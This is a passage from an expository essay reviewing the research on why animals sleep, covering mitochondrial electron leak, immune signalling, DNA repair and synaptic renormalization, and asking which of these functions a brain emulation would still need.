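One candidate involves mitochondria, the compartments where cells make most of their ATP. Enzymes strip electrons from food molecules and pass them along a chain of proteins to oxygen. This releases energy, which pumps protons across the mitochondrion's inner membrane, and the protons drive ATP production as they flow back. When a cell uses little ATP, protons build up and electrons accumulate in the chain. More electrons then leak out early and react with oxygen to form reactive oxygen species, which damage fats and proteins.

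Sarnataro, Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep*, argue that fruit flies need sleep because of this leak. They studied about two dozen neurons that put a fly to sleep when they fire. They kept flies awake for 12 hours overnight on a platform that tilted and snapped back every ten seconds, then compared gene activity in single brain cells from these flies and from rested ones.

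The activity of 122 genes had changed in the sleep-control neurons. Almost all the genes that became more active encode parts of the electron transport chain or of the machinery for making ATP, while genes for building synapses and releasing transmitters became less active. Sarnataro and colleagues found no such pattern in two other types of neuron, or in the other 12,850 brain cells taken together.

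These neurons are unusual because they are quiet while the fly is awake, when dopamine inhibits them. A waking fly eats, so fuel keeps arriving while the neurons use little of it. After a night without sleep, their ATP was about 20 percent higher than in rested flies. ATP also rose when heat aroused the flies and fell when the researchers made the neurons fire as they do in sleep.

*A half-center oscillator regulates sleep pressure* summarizes how the surplus leads to sleep. Electrons leak and form reactive oxygen species, which break up fats in the cell's membranes. The fragments react with a protein called Hyperkinetic, part of a channel that lets potassium out of the neuron. This makes the neuron easier to excite, so it fires more once nothing is arousing the fly, and the fly falls asleep.

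Sarnataro and colleagues, partly in earlier work, tested this account by altering the mitochondria of the sleep-control neurons:

| Change to the neurons | Effect in the mitochondria | Effect on sleep |
|---|---|---|
| An added enzyme, alternative oxidase | Spare electrons reach oxygen safely | Less sleep |
| Added uncoupling proteins | Protons flow back without making ATP, so the chain needs more electrons | Less sleep |
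| A light-driven proton pump, with an hour of green light | Light does the pumping, so electrons from food become surplus | More sleep |
| Forced splitting of mitochondria | Smaller mitochondria and less ATP | Less sleep, and no catching up after a lost night |
| Forced fusion of mitochondria | Larger, joined-up mitochondria | More sleep, and flies harder to wake |

In the light experiment, supplying these neurons with extra energy put the flies to sleep. If tiredness came from a shortage of fuel, it should have kept them awake. Gero Miesenböck, who led the work, says in The Transmitter's *Mitochondria set ‘ancient’ metabolic thermostat for sleep in flies* that reducing the leak cut the flies' need for sleep by about half.

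Sleep loss itself splits these mitochondria, which grow and join up again during recovery sleep, so the results for splitting can seem backward. Sarnataro interprets the splitting as a correction that reduces the flow of electrons into an overfull chain. On this interpretation, a neuron whose mitochondria split without the usual surplus of electrons becomes less excitable. Changing the shape of mitochondria in the two other types of neuron had no effect on sleep.

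From this evidence, Sarnataro and colleagues conclude that sleep, like aging, "may be an inescapable consequence of aerobic metabolism", meaning the use of oxygen to extract energy from food. People with mitochondrial diseases often report an overwhelming tiredness unrelated to their muscles. Sarnataro and colleagues also note that, across mammals, daily sleep rises with the amount of oxygen used per gram of body weight. Small mammals use oxygen faster, sleep more and die younger. Metabolism could therefore explain why bats sleep so much more than elephants, but so could ecology. Size, diet and danger vary together, so the correlation can't show which explanation is right.

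### Doubts, and the missing test in mammals

*Animals Sleep Because Electrons Leak*, in Lius, quotes Van Savage, a theoretical biologist who took no part in the work, calling it "the smoking gun". Other researchers accept the experiments but question what they show about the purpose of sleep. Giorgio Gilestro, of Imperial College London, told The Transmitter that a signal for sleep should not be confused with its function. A full stomach stops an animal from eating, but the purpose of eating is to get calories. The electron leak might likewise regulate sleep without being its function.

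Keith Hengen, of Washington University in St. Louis, objected that the changes are confined to a few neurons. If sleep exists to deal with the leak, he argued, every part of the brain that works hard during waking should show it. Miesenböck replied that these neurons may leak more than others and act like a fuse, which blows before the rest of the house catches fire. That is plausible, but it assumes that sleep prevents widespread damage, and the experiments altered and measured the leak in these few neurons.

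Later work in flies and worms supports a role for mitochondria, though not an exclusive one. *Brain Transcriptomics Across Diverse Sleep-Wake Manipulations Reveals Multiple Homeostatic Pathways in Drosophila* compared whole fly brains after several ways of causing or preventing sleep. It found no single strong marker of sleep pressure in gene activity, but the genes involved included mitochondrial genes and genes for signaling molecules, immune responses and making proteins. *Reverse electron transfer at mitochondrial complex I restrains dopaminergic neuron activity* traces a related signal to dopamine neurons in flies. This signal affects sleep mainly in young flies and doesn't depend on ATP running out. In worms, *KIN-29 SIK regulates stress-induced sleep through mitochondrial redox signaling* connects reactive oxygen species to sleep after stress.

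We don't yet know whether any of this holds for mammals. Sleep loss does change their mitochondria, but not always as it does in the fly's sleep-control neurons. According to the review by Sarnataro, adolescent mice that lost about 70 percent of their sleep for four days had larger mitochondria in the front of the cortex, some of them very large, whereas the fly neurons had smaller ones. In rats that went 72 hours without REM sleep, the hippocampus, a region important for memory, had signs of mitochondrial damage, including the release of a protein that can trigger cell death. These findings are correlations, and stress complicates them, as it does most sleep-deprivation studies.

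In the nearest thing to a causal test, researchers targeted the neurons that run the brain's daily clock and removed a protein their mitochondria need in order to fuse. The animals' daily rhythm and sleep both suffered. This suggests that mitochondria matter to the timing of sleep, but it doesn't test whether an electron leak creates the need for sleep. A direct test would repeat the fly manipulations in a mammal's sleep-control neurons, and nobody appears to have published one. Miesenböck told Lius that he expects the same mechanism in mammals but "formally, it needs to be proven". In September 2026, Pandi-Perumal and colleagues, who favor a mitochondrial theory, still described much of the evidence as correlative.

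Öz (2026), in *Scientists May Have Found The Brain's Hidden Sleep Switch*, reports that suppressing certain brain cells kept mice awake for more than six extra hours a day and cut their NREM sleep by nearly 70 percent, without the usual urge to catch up. Most of the mice survived for weeks, and the survivors could still form lasting memories. This may count indirectly against the idea that sleep is the brain's main protection against its own metabolism, since one might expect losing that protection to do rapid and general harm. However, some of the mice died, the rest still had nearly a third of their NREM sleep, and the experiment did not test electron leak.

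### The energy budget of an emulation

An emulation has no body, so it has no bodily energy to save or divert to repair. It could face a similar allocation problem if processors were scarce. Its operators might then postpone some internal work until the emulated person was idle, but adding hardware would remove the need.

Like waste proteins, ATP and glycogen exist only in an emulation that models the chemistry of cells, but even a simpler model has to account for their effects. High ATP closes one type of potassium channel, which makes some neurons easier to excite, including neurons that control sleep and hunger. The builders could make a small edit to the chemistry to hold ATP at its rested level without any offline period, but this could noticeably change when the emulation felt sleepy or hungry.

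Software has no membranes for oxygen to damage, but builders who copied the behavior of sleep-control neurons might include a rule that makes these neurons more excitable with every hour awake. The emulation would then get sleepy in response to damage that never happens. In a fly, reducing the electron leak in the sleep-control neurons alone may be risky, because the rest of the brain keeps leaking electrons. An emulation without mitochondria would not face this risk.

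That doesn't make the edit safe, since both Savage and Miesenböck think sleep may have taken on other functions, such as storing memories, after it evolved for metabolic reasons.

When activity isn't worthwhile, pausing an emulation is better than having it stay still. Its operators can pause it when it has nothing to do or when electricity is expensive, and restart it from exactly the same state.

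Sleep would not necessarily lower the electricity bill either, since simulated neurons cost computation whether the emulated person is awake or asleep. Suppose that a program updates every neuron at fixed intervals and does extra work whenever a neuron fires a spike, the brief electrical pulse that carries its signal. The number of operations per second is then roughly

C = N × (u/Δt + r × K × s)

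Here N is the number of neurons, Δt the interval between updates, u the number of operations in one update, r the average number of spikes per neuron per second, K the number of synapses each spike reaches, and s the number of operations at each synapse. Only the second term in the brackets depends on spikes.

The computation an emulation would save by reducing firing depends heavily on the neuron model, as some invented but plausible numbers illustrate. Suppose each neuron fires once per second and has 7,000 synapses, and each spike takes 10 operations per synapse. Spikes then take 70,000 operations per neuron per second. A detailed model might also update each neuron 10,000 times a second at 1,000 operations per update, which adds 10 million operations per second. Even silencing the whole brain would then save less than 1 percent of the total. A very simple model might need only 1,000 updates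 a second at 10 operations each, which adds 10,000 operations per second. Halving the firing rate would then save about 44 percent.

Fewer spikes save computation when the model of each neuron is simple, or when the program does no work on a neuron until a spike arrives. They save almost none if the program recalculates every synapse or chemical reaction at every step, as a very faithful emulation might have to. Some specialized chips use little power for neurons that aren't firing, but ordinary processors draw some power even when idle.

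Even in the favorable cases, simulating sleep is an inefficient way to save computation, because neurons still fire during the ON periods of NREM sleep and the brain is about as active in REM sleep as in waking. Pausing an emulation for eight hours in every 24 would cut its computation by a third, whatever model it uses, and the person would not notice the gap.

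## Immune regulation and repair of cells

Infection makes people sleepy, and losing sleep weakens some immune responses. An emulation has no infections to fight, so it would not need sleep for that purpose. But the immune signals that cause sleepiness also affect mood and alertness in a healthy brain.

### Immune signals that cause sleep

In 1909, researchers in Japan and France found that cerebrospinal fluid from sleep-deprived dogs put well-rested dogs to sleep. Researchers did not extract a substance responsible until 1975, according to *The Sleep-Immune Crosstalk in Health and Disease*, a review. The substance was a muramyl peptide, a fragment that white blood cells release when they digest bacteria. These fragments cause the cells to make cytokines, small proteins that carry signals between cells. Researchers discovered in 1983 and 1984 that the cytokine interleukin-1 (IL-1) promotes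 sleep, according to *Tripping on the edge of consciousness*, a memoir by one of the scientists involved.

If a substance regulates normal sleep, adding it should increase sleep, blocking it should reduce sleep, and its natural level should follow the daily cycle of sleep and waking. In animals, IL-1 and another cytokine, tumor necrosis factor (TNF), meet these conditions for NREM sleep. During the 12 daylight hours, when mice mostly rest, mice without a working IL-1 receptor spent 34.8 percent of the time in NREM sleep, compared with 50.5 percent for ordinary mice, a difference of almost two hours (*Interleukin-1 receptor (IL-1R) mediates epilepsy-induced sleep disruption*). They also had half as much REM sleep, even though extra IL-1 usually suppresses REM sleep. Growing up without the receptor may have affected the mice in ways other than blocking the IL-1 signal.

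IL-1 also has a role in healthy animals. *Neuroinflammation, Sleep, and Circadian Rhythms* notes that the form IL-1β increases in the rodent cortex with waking activity, perhaps because the brain areas in use produce it. Gut bacteria may also contribute, since rats given antibiotics against them had less NREM sleep.

The evidence from people is weaker and partly contradicts the animal work. Slow-wave activity increased in healthy volunteers given anakinra, a drug that blocks IL-1's receptor, although the animal results implied that they would sleep less deeply. Injections of two other cytokines did not change volunteers' sleep that night.

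During an infection, animals usually have more NREM sleep and less REM sleep. One explanation is that NREM sleep frees energy for the immune system, while cutting REM sleep helps produce a fever, because an animal can't shiver in REM sleep. Rabbits infected with *E. coli* were less likely to die if their NREM sleep increased, although those rabbits may simply have been less ill. In people, a very mild immune reaction can deepen NREM sleep, but a stronger one with fever breaks it up. In the only experiment to record brain waves in volunteers with a cold, the volunteers slept less.

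Immune signals also change what people want to do. In *Peripheral Inflammation and Sleep Loss Induce Coordinated Motivational Changes*, Axelsson, Lekander and colleagues (2026) tested 56 adults after two nights with nine hours in bed and after two nights with four. They also tested them about a day after a COVID-19 vaccination combined with one of those schedules. Short sleep and vaccination each increased people's desire for sleep and reduced their desire for physical and social activity. Short sleep also increased the inflammation that followed vaccination. Nobody received a placebo injection, so some of the vaccine's apparent effect on motivation may have come from expecting to feel unwell.

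### Sleep loss and vaccination

Sleep loss changes many immune measurements, but the body often compensates. Natural killer cells, which destroy infected cells, were less active on the morning after a night of lost sleep. In another experiment, their activity was normal by the following evening and higher than normal after a second night without sleep. A single blood test can therefore show harm, no effect or an apparent benefit, depending on when researchers take it. Whether people become ill is a more useful measure. *The association between self-reported sleep problems, infection, and antibiotic use in patients* cites two studies in which healthy adults who had been sleeping less were more likely to develop a cold after researchers exposed them to a cold virus.

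Vaccination allows a cleaner test, because everyone receives the same dose at a known time. In the first human trial, healthy young men spent four hours a night in bed for six nights and received a flu vaccine on the morning after the fourth. They then had a week of 12-hour nights to recover. Ten days after the injection, they had less than half the antibodies of men who had kept their usual hours, but by three to four weeks the two groups no longer differed, according to *Psychological and Behavioral Predictors of Vaccine Efficacy*.

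The effect lasted longer with hepatitis A vaccine. People who slept normally on the night after the injection had about twice the antibody response of people who stayed awake. One trial still found a clear difference a year later. Three people in its sleepless group had too few antibodies for protection and needed an extra dose, while everyone who had slept was protected.

In *Acute sleep deprivation has no lasting effects on the human antibody titer*, Benedict, Brytting and colleagues (2012) gave 24 students a swine flu vaccine and kept 11 of them awake that night. Five days later, the sleep-deprived men had about 60 percent fewer antibodies than the men who had slept. Women showed no difference that day, and neither sex showed one on days 10, 17 or 52. The result for men compares six people with five, and the researchers did not measure the students' antibodies before the vaccination.

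*A meta-analysis of the associations between insufficient sleep duration and antibody response* (Spiegel, Rey and colleagues, 2023) pooled the available studies. In studies where researchers measured or controlled sleep (304 people), short sleep was associated with a clearly weaker antibody response, with an effect size of 0.79 (0.8 is conventionally considered large). The effect size was 0.93 in men and 0.42 in women, but the estimate for women was too uncertain to rule out no effect. In studies where people reported their own sleep (504 people), the effect size was 0.29 and not statistically significant.

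A later study, *The effect of sleep and shift work on the primary immune response* (Brouwers, Çobanoğlu and colleagues, 2024), followed 24 day workers and 21 night workers after their first dose of an mRNA COVID-19 vaccine. The night workers slept about an hour and a half less on each of the two days after the injection. Their antibody levels were no lower than the day workers', and their T cells, white blood cells that help fight infection, responded more strongly four weeks later. The researchers had hoped to recruit 100 people, so they could have missed a modest effect. *Objectively measured peri-vaccination sleep does not predict COVID-19 breakthrough infection*, which used wearable trackers, found no link between sleep around vaccination and later infection.

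These findings can be reconciled if serious sleep loss delays the first wave of antibodies while milder loss has little effect. The night workers still slept more than five hours a day, whereas the volunteers in the earlier trials lost either one whole night of sleep or nearly half their sleep for six nights. Responses to some vaccines may also depend more on sleep than responses to others. Results in mice are also inconsistent. In an early experiment, immunized mice that lost seven hours of sleep after exposure to flu failed to clear the virus, as if they had never been immunized, but later experiments did not find so large an effect.

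### DNA breaks and a protein that detects them

Cells constantly repair their DNA. The most serious damage is a double-strand break, which cuts both strands of the molecule. Zada, Bronshtein and colleagues watched chromosomes inside single cells of living zebrafish (*Sleep increases chromosome dynamics to enable reduction of accumulating DNA damage*, 2019). While the fish were awake, the chromosomes in their neurons moved little and breaks accumulated. During sleep, these chromosomes moved more and the number of breaks fell. Chromosomes in two other types of cell did not move more during sleep.

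Zada, Sela and colleagues, in *Parp1 promotes sleep, which enhances DNA repair in neurons* (2021), then tested whether DNA damage causes sleep. They varied the length of the night for zebrafish larvae and found that six hours of unbroken sleep was enough to return damage in part of the forebrain to normal. They also caused DNA breaks with a drug that overexcites neurons, light that made genetically altered neurons fire, or ultraviolet light, and the larvae slept more after each. Across the experiments, the amount of damage correlated strongly with how long the larvae slept afterward (0.76) and only weakly with how long they had slept before (0.3).

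The proposed link between damage and sleep is PARP1, a protein that attaches to the loose ends of broken DNA and starts the repair. Fish larvae with extra PARP1 slept more, and those with less PARP1 slept less. A drug that blocks PARP1 reduced sleep and repair in the fish, and briefly reduced NREM sleep and slow-wave activity in mice. Zada and colleagues also made larvae produce a protein that restricts chromosome movement. Fewer repair proteins gathered at the breaks, damage increased and the larvae slept more. This suggests that sleep lasts longer when repair is going badly.

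Jellyfish and sea anemones, which have neurons but no brain or other central nervous system, show a similar pattern. Researchers established in 2017 that *Cassiopea*, a jellyfish that pulses continuously but more slowly at night, meets the usual criteria for sleep (*Looking back*, a review). In January 2026 a team that included Lior Appelbaum, who also worked on the zebrafish experiments, reported that jellyfish and sea anemones sleep about a third of the time (Smithsonian Magazine's *Even Though They Don't Have Brains, Jellyfish and Sea Anemones Sleep*). When the researchers damaged the animals' DNA with chemicals or light, the animals slept longer and the damage then decreased (Nautilus' *The Deep Evolutionary Roots of Sleep*).

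If an animal with no brain repairs its neurons while it sleeps, repair may be an older function of sleep than complex memory. Hearn, in *What an ancient jellyfish can teach us about sleep*, and Savage and Miesenböck all suggest that memory storage came later. Its later origin doesn't make memory storage less important to a human brain.

These experiments also don't show that the repair requires sleep. Chiara Cirelli, a sleep researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, wished that the team had kept some of the damaged jellyfish and anemones awake for comparison. In the university's *Even though they don't have brains to rest, jellyfish and sea anemones*, she suggested that similar repair might occur in animals that are awake but not learning. A population of Mexican cavefish that sleeps very little has more of a standard marker of DNA damage in its brains than related surface fish,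 but *Elevated DNA damage without signs of aging in the short-sleeping Mexican cavefish* reports no sign that the cavefish age faster. Sleeping less may well leave more breaks unrepaired, but at least one species seems to tolerate them.

### Recycling worn-out parts

Autophagy is how a cell recycles its own parts. A membrane forms a bubble around damaged proteins or worn-out structures, such as old mitochondria. The bubble then merges with a compartment full of enzymes, which break down the contents so the cell can reuse the pieces. Autophagy runs at a low level all the time and speeds up when food is scarce.

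Autophagy also follows a daily rhythm. In the liver and hippocampus of mice, it peaks in the afternoon, when mice are usually resting, and falls after dark. The body's clock and the timing of meals also drive autophagy, so this rhythm isn't clear evidence that it needs sleep. In *Rest, Repair, Repeat*, Ullern, Schnur and colleagues (2025) review evidence that losing sleep may increase autophagy, which would be surprising if cells could do this work only during sleep. They also find the methods in this field weak. Many experiments measure a protein on the recycling bubbles, but a high level can mean either that cells are making more bubbles or failing to empty them.

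### Breaks that arise from learning

Some DNA breaks are a normal part of learning. When a neuron is very active, an enzyme can cut both strands of the DNA next to certain genes, which lets the cell switch them on quickly. Some of these genes help the neuron change its synapses. *Sleep and circadian regulation of DNA repair and retrotransposons in neuronal genome* cites studies of flies and mice in which DNA damage increased after an animal explored a new place or learned something, and repair was most active during sleep. *PARP1 in the intersection of different DNA repair pathways, memory formation* (De Oliveira Alvares and Feltes, 2024) connects PARP1 to memory as well as to repair and sleep pressure.

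Repairing these DNA breaks is cell maintenance, even though computation causes them. An emulation needs only their effect, which is that strong activity switches on a gene whose product then alters the synapse. Software can apply that rule without creating breaks that need repair.

The timing of repair could still matter. If a gene stays active until the cell mends the break beside it, the speed of repair would influence how much the synapse changes, and that speed may differ between sleep and waking. The builders would then have to copy how long the gene stays on in each state. Otherwise, an emulation that skipped sleep might learn differently from the original, even though it has no DNA. Similarly, in some of the neurons that run a fly's daily clock, autophagy rises and falls along with changes in the neurons' plasticity, so a model may have to include its effects on synapses even if it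 leaves out the recycling.

### An emulated brain without immune signals

An emulation has no germs to fight, no DNA to repair and no worn-out proteins to recycle. The original's immunity to diseases comes from white blood cells and the antibodies they make, so the emulation could lose it without losing any of the person's memories. But copying PARP1's effects on neurons could still make the emulation sleepy for no useful reason, as could copying the effects of the electron leak.

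Immune signals are harder to leave out because the healthy brain uses them too. Neurons and their supporting cells make cytokines (*Functions and Mechanisms of Sleep*). Other cytokines come from outside the brain tissue, so a scan of the brain alone could miss their source. In healthy mice, for example, immune cells in the membranes around the brain release a cytokine called IL-17A, which acts on neurons in the cortex and affects anxiety-like behavior (*Cytokine-mediated immune-to-brain signaling in neural circuit disorders*). *Cortical circuits linking peripheral inflammation to affective states* mentions that TNF from white blood cells affects the cortex during learning.

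If a model omits one of these signals, its neurons behave as though the signal's level were zero, when the healthy level is higher. Judging by the mice without IL-1 receptors, a human emulation without IL-1 might sleep less than the original, or more deeply if the anakinra result is a better guide. Without the other signals, it might be more or less anxious than the original, or learn differently.

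The builders could avoid this by fixing each signal at a typical healthy level, which would take no time offline. If they instead copied the level from someone scanned the day after a vaccination, the emulation might permanently want rest and avoid company and exercise, as Axelsson's volunteers did for a day.

Even a well-chosen constant would remove the signal's rise and fall. If IL-1β helps make people sleepy after a day's mental work, fixing its level would reduce the sleepiness but not necessarily the need for sleep. A more faithful model would let IL-1β increase with the activity of each brain area and fall again during sleep, and fix only the signals that come from the rest of the body. The emulation would then still get tired after a hard day, but unlike the original it would never feel ill.

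## Renormalizing synaptic strength

Even the simplest emulation would include synaptic strengths, though it could leave out waste proteins and broken DNA. If sleep restores something about the synapses, an emulation that keeps learning may need that function too.

The Wisconsin sleep researchers Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli have argued since 2003 that the basic function of sleep is to restore synapses. According to their synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, learning during the day strengthens synapses on balance, and sleep returns their overall strength to a baseline, a process called synaptic renormalization. *Sleep function and synaptic homeostasis* (2006) describes this baseline as a level that the brain has the energy and space to sustain and that suits learning and memory.

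### Why learning would strengthen synapses on balance

In *Sleep and the Price of Plasticity*, Tononi and Cirelli (2014) argue that new learning should mostly strengthen synapses, with exceptions such as some of the changes that occur when an animal unlearns a fear. They reason that a neuron has thousands of inputs but only one output, and firing uses energy, so it should stay silent most of the time and fire strongly for only a few input patterns. These patterns are "suspicious coincidences", inputs that arrive together more often than chance would predict, which suggests a real cause such as an object. The neuron can signal a coincidence to other neurons only by firing, and it fires reliably only if the synapses that carry the coincidence are strong.

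Strong synapses use more energy, need more supplies and put cells under stress. They also make a neuron less selective, because more combinations of inputs can make it fire, including accidental ones. If synapses have a maximum strength, one that has reached it can't record anything further.

A neuron could in principle weaken some synapses during the day to make up for the ones it strengthens. Tononi and Cirelli object that a single day is a biased sample of what a person knows. If you spent the day with a new acquaintance, and your brain compensated that evening by weakening whichever synapses you hadn't used, you would remember the acquaintance and forget your old friends. In sleep, the brain's spontaneous activity ranges over old memories as well as new ones, so it better indicates which synapses matter. Tononi and Cirelli also think that synapses should mostly not strengthen during sleep,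 since the brain might then learn from its own dreams.

### A neuron with ten synapses

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a neuron has ten synapses of strength 1.0 and fires when the synapses active at one moment add up to at least 2.6, so it takes three of them to make it fire. During the day, the neuron learns a coincidence between two of its inputs. Those two synapses gain 0.5 each, and the other eight gain 0.05 each from incidental activity, which raises the total from 10 to 11.4. The learned pair now adds up to 3.0, enough to make the neuron fire without any other input.

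If every day is the same and nothing weakens the synapses, the neuron soon responds to the wrong things. By the second evening, one of the pair together with any ordinary synapse is enough to make it fire (2.0 + 1.1). By the fourth, each of the pair has a strength of 3.0 and can make the neuron fire alone, so the neuron no longer detects a coincidence. If 3.0 is also the maximum, the pair has saturated in four days. The other eight strengthen more slowly and reach the maximum on day 40, when all ten synapses are equal again and the memory is lost.

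A night's renormalization can bring the total back to 10 in several ways:

| | Each of the learned pair | Each of the other eight | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Evening | 1.50 | 1.05 | 11.4 | 1.43 |
| After multiplying all ten by 0.877 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 10 | 1.43 |
| After subtracting 0.14 from each | 1.36 | 0.91 | 10 | 1.49 |
| After sparing the pair and weakening only the rest | 1.50 | 0.875 | 10 | 1.71 |

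Under each rule, the learned pair still makes the neuron fire the next morning, while one learned synapse plus one ordinary one does not. Multiplication leaves the ratio between strong and weak synapses unchanged. Subtraction raises it, because 0.14 is a larger share of a weak synapse than of a strong one, and sparing the pair raises it most. So a memory can stand out more in the morning than it did the night before, even though no synapse has grown stronger. Tononi and Cirelli call this selective weakening "down-selection". In *Sleep-Dependent Synaptic Down-Selection (I)*, Nere, Hashmi and colleagues (2013), from the same group, used it in computer simulations to reproduce the benefits of sleep for memory without any strengthening overnight.

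Holding total synaptic strength constant doesn't fully protect a synapse that strengthens every day from saturating. If the same pair strengthens each day and every synapse is multiplied by 0.877 each night, the pair still reaches the maximum on the eighth day. Renormalization works much better when a different pair strengthens each day, in rotation. Nightly multiplication then keeps every synapse at or below 1.5, while all ten would saturate within 15 days without it.

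The steady daily gain in synaptic strength is also an assumption. Nagai, de Vivo and colleagues (2021) did the study reported in *Effects of Severe Sleep Disruption on the Synaptic Ultrastructure of Young Mice* because nobody knew whether synapses keep strengthening during long sleep loss.

### Mouse synapses under the electron microscope

Stronger synapses tend to be larger, so the hypothesis predicts that synapses should be smaller after sleep. *Ultrastructural Evidence for Synaptic Scaling Across the Wake/sleep Cycle* (de Vivo, Bellesi and colleagues, 2017), a study led by Tononi and Cirelli, compared three groups of four mice. The first group had slept for at least three-quarters of about seven daylight hours. The second had been kept awake over the same hours with a supply of new objects. The third had been awake spontaneously for most of about seven hours at night. The team reconstructed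 6,920 synapses from the motor and sensory cortex and measured the area of contact between the sending and receiving neurons. The people who traced the outlines did not know which mice had slept.

The contact area was on average 18.9 percent smaller after sleep than after spontaneous waking, and 17.5 percent smaller than after enforced waking. The two waking groups did not differ, which is evidence against time of day or the stress of enforced waking as the explanation. The number of synapses stayed about the same.

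The shrinkage was also selective. About 80 percent of synapses shrank in proportion to their size, while the largest 20 percent did not shrink measurably. This somewhat resembles the last row of the table, except that a large synapse was not necessarily strengthened by the previous day's learning. De Vivo and colleagues suggest that the largest synapses may belong to established memories.

Electron microscopy requires dead tissue, so the study compared different mice and could not follow the same synapse over time. De Vivo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the change happens during waking and how much during sleep, or rule out that a few synapses grow during sleep. The mice were also just a month old. Puentes-Mestril and Aton (2017), in *Linking Network Activity to Synaptic Plasticity during Sleep*, point out that adolescent rodents eliminate synapses much faster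 than adults do, so some of the evidence may reflect a brain that is still developing.

Counts of AMPA receptors partly support the hypothesis. Tononi and Cirelli report that rats had 30 to 40 percent more of one type of receptor at their synapses after waking than after sleep. Puentes-Mestril and Aton describe a later experiment in which mice had about 20 percent fewer receptors during their usual sleeping hours than during their waking hours. But keeping the mice awake did not change the number, so the body's daily clock may have caused the difference.

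Vogt, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested saturation more directly in *Sleep need driven oscillation of glutamate synaptic phenotype*. They looked for "silent" synapses, which have another kind of glutamate receptor but no working AMPA receptors. These synapses are a reserve for learning, since a neuron can bring them into use by adding AMPA receptors. Rested mice had many, sleep-deprived mice had almost none, and recovery sleep restored them, as would be expected if waking uses up the capacity to learn. But each group had only three mice, and the researchers kept the sleep-deprived mice awake on a slow treadmill while studying the motor cortex. A reviewer objected that walking, rather than sleep loss, might have changed the synapses. Another group had found no such difference between mice whose natural sleep histories differed.

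### Following the same neurons in zebrafish

Suppermpool, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep pressure modulates single-neuron synapse number in zebrafish*, avoided the problem of comparing different animals by counting synapses repeatedly in the same living fish. In week-old larvae, they made the excitatory synapses glow on single neurons in the tectum, a brain region that processes vision. The neurons had an average of 137 of these synapses in the morning, 153 near the end of the day and 146 the next morning. The synapses also grew brighter by day and dimmer by night, which suggests that they changed in strength as well as in number.

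The fish larvae's neurons lost 1.7 synapses an hour over the first four hours of the night, and none that the researchers could detect after that. When the researchers kept other larvae awake for those first four hours by nudging them with a paintbrush, the neurons gained 2.8 synapses an hour, then lost 2.2 an hour once the larvae could sleep. Both groups were at the same point in their daily rhythm, so this is good evidence that sleep and waking affect the number of synapses independently of the body clock.

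However, when the researchers used drugs to put fish to sleep at a time of low sleep pressure, the neurons lost synapses only if the drugs also raised adenosine, which promotes sleep, and suppressed noradrenaline. Some of a night's sleep may therefore do little renormalizing. One type of neuron usually gained synapses at night instead, and lost them during sleep only after the fish had been kept up late. Exceptions like these don't rule out the hypothesis, but they make it hard to treat sleep as lowering a single total of synaptic strength across the whole brain.

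### People awake for 28 hours

Nobody can count synapses in a living person. *Sleep deprivation increases levels of the synaptic density marker SV2A* (Elmenhorst, Foerges and colleagues, June 2026) reports the closest substitute so far. The researchers used positron emission tomography (PET), a scan that detects a radioactive tracer, and chose a tracer that binds to the protein SV2A. This protein sits on the small packets of transmitter in the sending half of a synapse, and researchers often use it to estimate the number of synapses.

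Forty healthy adults had two scans each. Half slept normally in between, and the other half had been awake for about 28 hours by the second scan. In the sleep-deprived group, the SV2A signal rose significantly in six of the eight brain regions studied, including by 5.6 percent in the hippocampus, 4.6 percent in the thalamus and 3.2 percent in one part of the cortex. It barely changed in the people who slept. People whose signal rose more also had a larger rise in slow-wave activity during a two-hour nap afterward, so the marker seems to track sleep pressure. It did not track how sleepy people felt or how badly they did on an attention test.

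This result fits the hypothesis, but SV2A is not a measure of synaptic strength. A stronger signal could mean more synapses, more packets at each synapse or more SV2A on each packet. Inhibitory synapses, which quiet the receiving neuron, contain SV2A too. The scan also does not measure the AMPA receptors on the other side of the synapse.

Three weeks later, a team that included Elmenhorst published a mouse study that used the same tracer and found the opposite. In *Sleep differentially modulates synaptic vesicle protein 2A and spine density*, Ma, Braun and colleagues (2026) kept mice awake for 12 hours and found that the SV2A signal fell by 21 to 23 percent in most regions. In separate tissue samples, they counted dendritic spines, the small bumps on which most excitatory synapses sit. Spine numbers tended to rise after sleep loss and fall over the normal hours of sleep, as the hypothesis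 predicts, but few of these changes were statistically significant.

Ma and colleagues suggest that in mice, long waking may use up packets of transmitter even while spines multiply, and that people may differ because they stay mentally busy when kept awake. That may be right, but if the marker can fall while spines multiply, a rise in the marker is weak evidence about synapses in people. The human scans show that a sleepless night changes something at synapses across much of the brain, but not that the synapses became stronger.

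### Synapses that grow stronger in sleep

Other experiments have found the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. After mice or cats see something new, neurons in their visual cortex respond to it more strongly, but only once the animals have slept. In cats, responses in the part of the cortex that handles touch increased over a period of slow-wave sleep. Mice that had practiced a movement formed about twice as many new spines in the motor cortex when they slept as when researchers kept them awake. In one study, five hours of sleep loss reduced the density of spines in the hippocampus by about 20 percent.

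*Impacts of Sleep Loss versus Waking Experience on Brain Plasticity* (Havekes and Aton, 2020) attributes much of the contradiction to how researchers keep animals awake. The studies that found synapses strengthening during waking mostly used new objects, new cages, running wheels or forced movement, which all cause learning themselves. Those that found synapses weakening mostly used "gentle handling", such as tapping on the cage or stroking the animal with a brush. Havekes and Aton propose that novelty strengthens synapses, whereas wakefulness itself tends to weaken them.

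If they are right, the agreement between de Vivo's two waking groups is weaker evidence than it looks. Puentes-Mestril and Aton note that both groups had new objects and running wheels, while the sleeping mice did not. Running in a wheel exercises the motor and sensory cortex, where de Vivo's team measured synapses.

Ma's later count of spines and Suppermpool's later work on zebrafish fit this explanation less well, since both used gentle handling and still found gains after sleep loss, although being handled with a paintbrush was presumably new to the week-old fish. Differences between brain regions probably matter as well, because much of the evidence that sleep loss weakens synapses comes from the hippocampus, while much of the evidence that it strengthens them comes from the cortex. Bellesi and De Vivo (2020), who had both worked on the electron microscope study, called the direction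 of synaptic change in sleep "a controversial topic".

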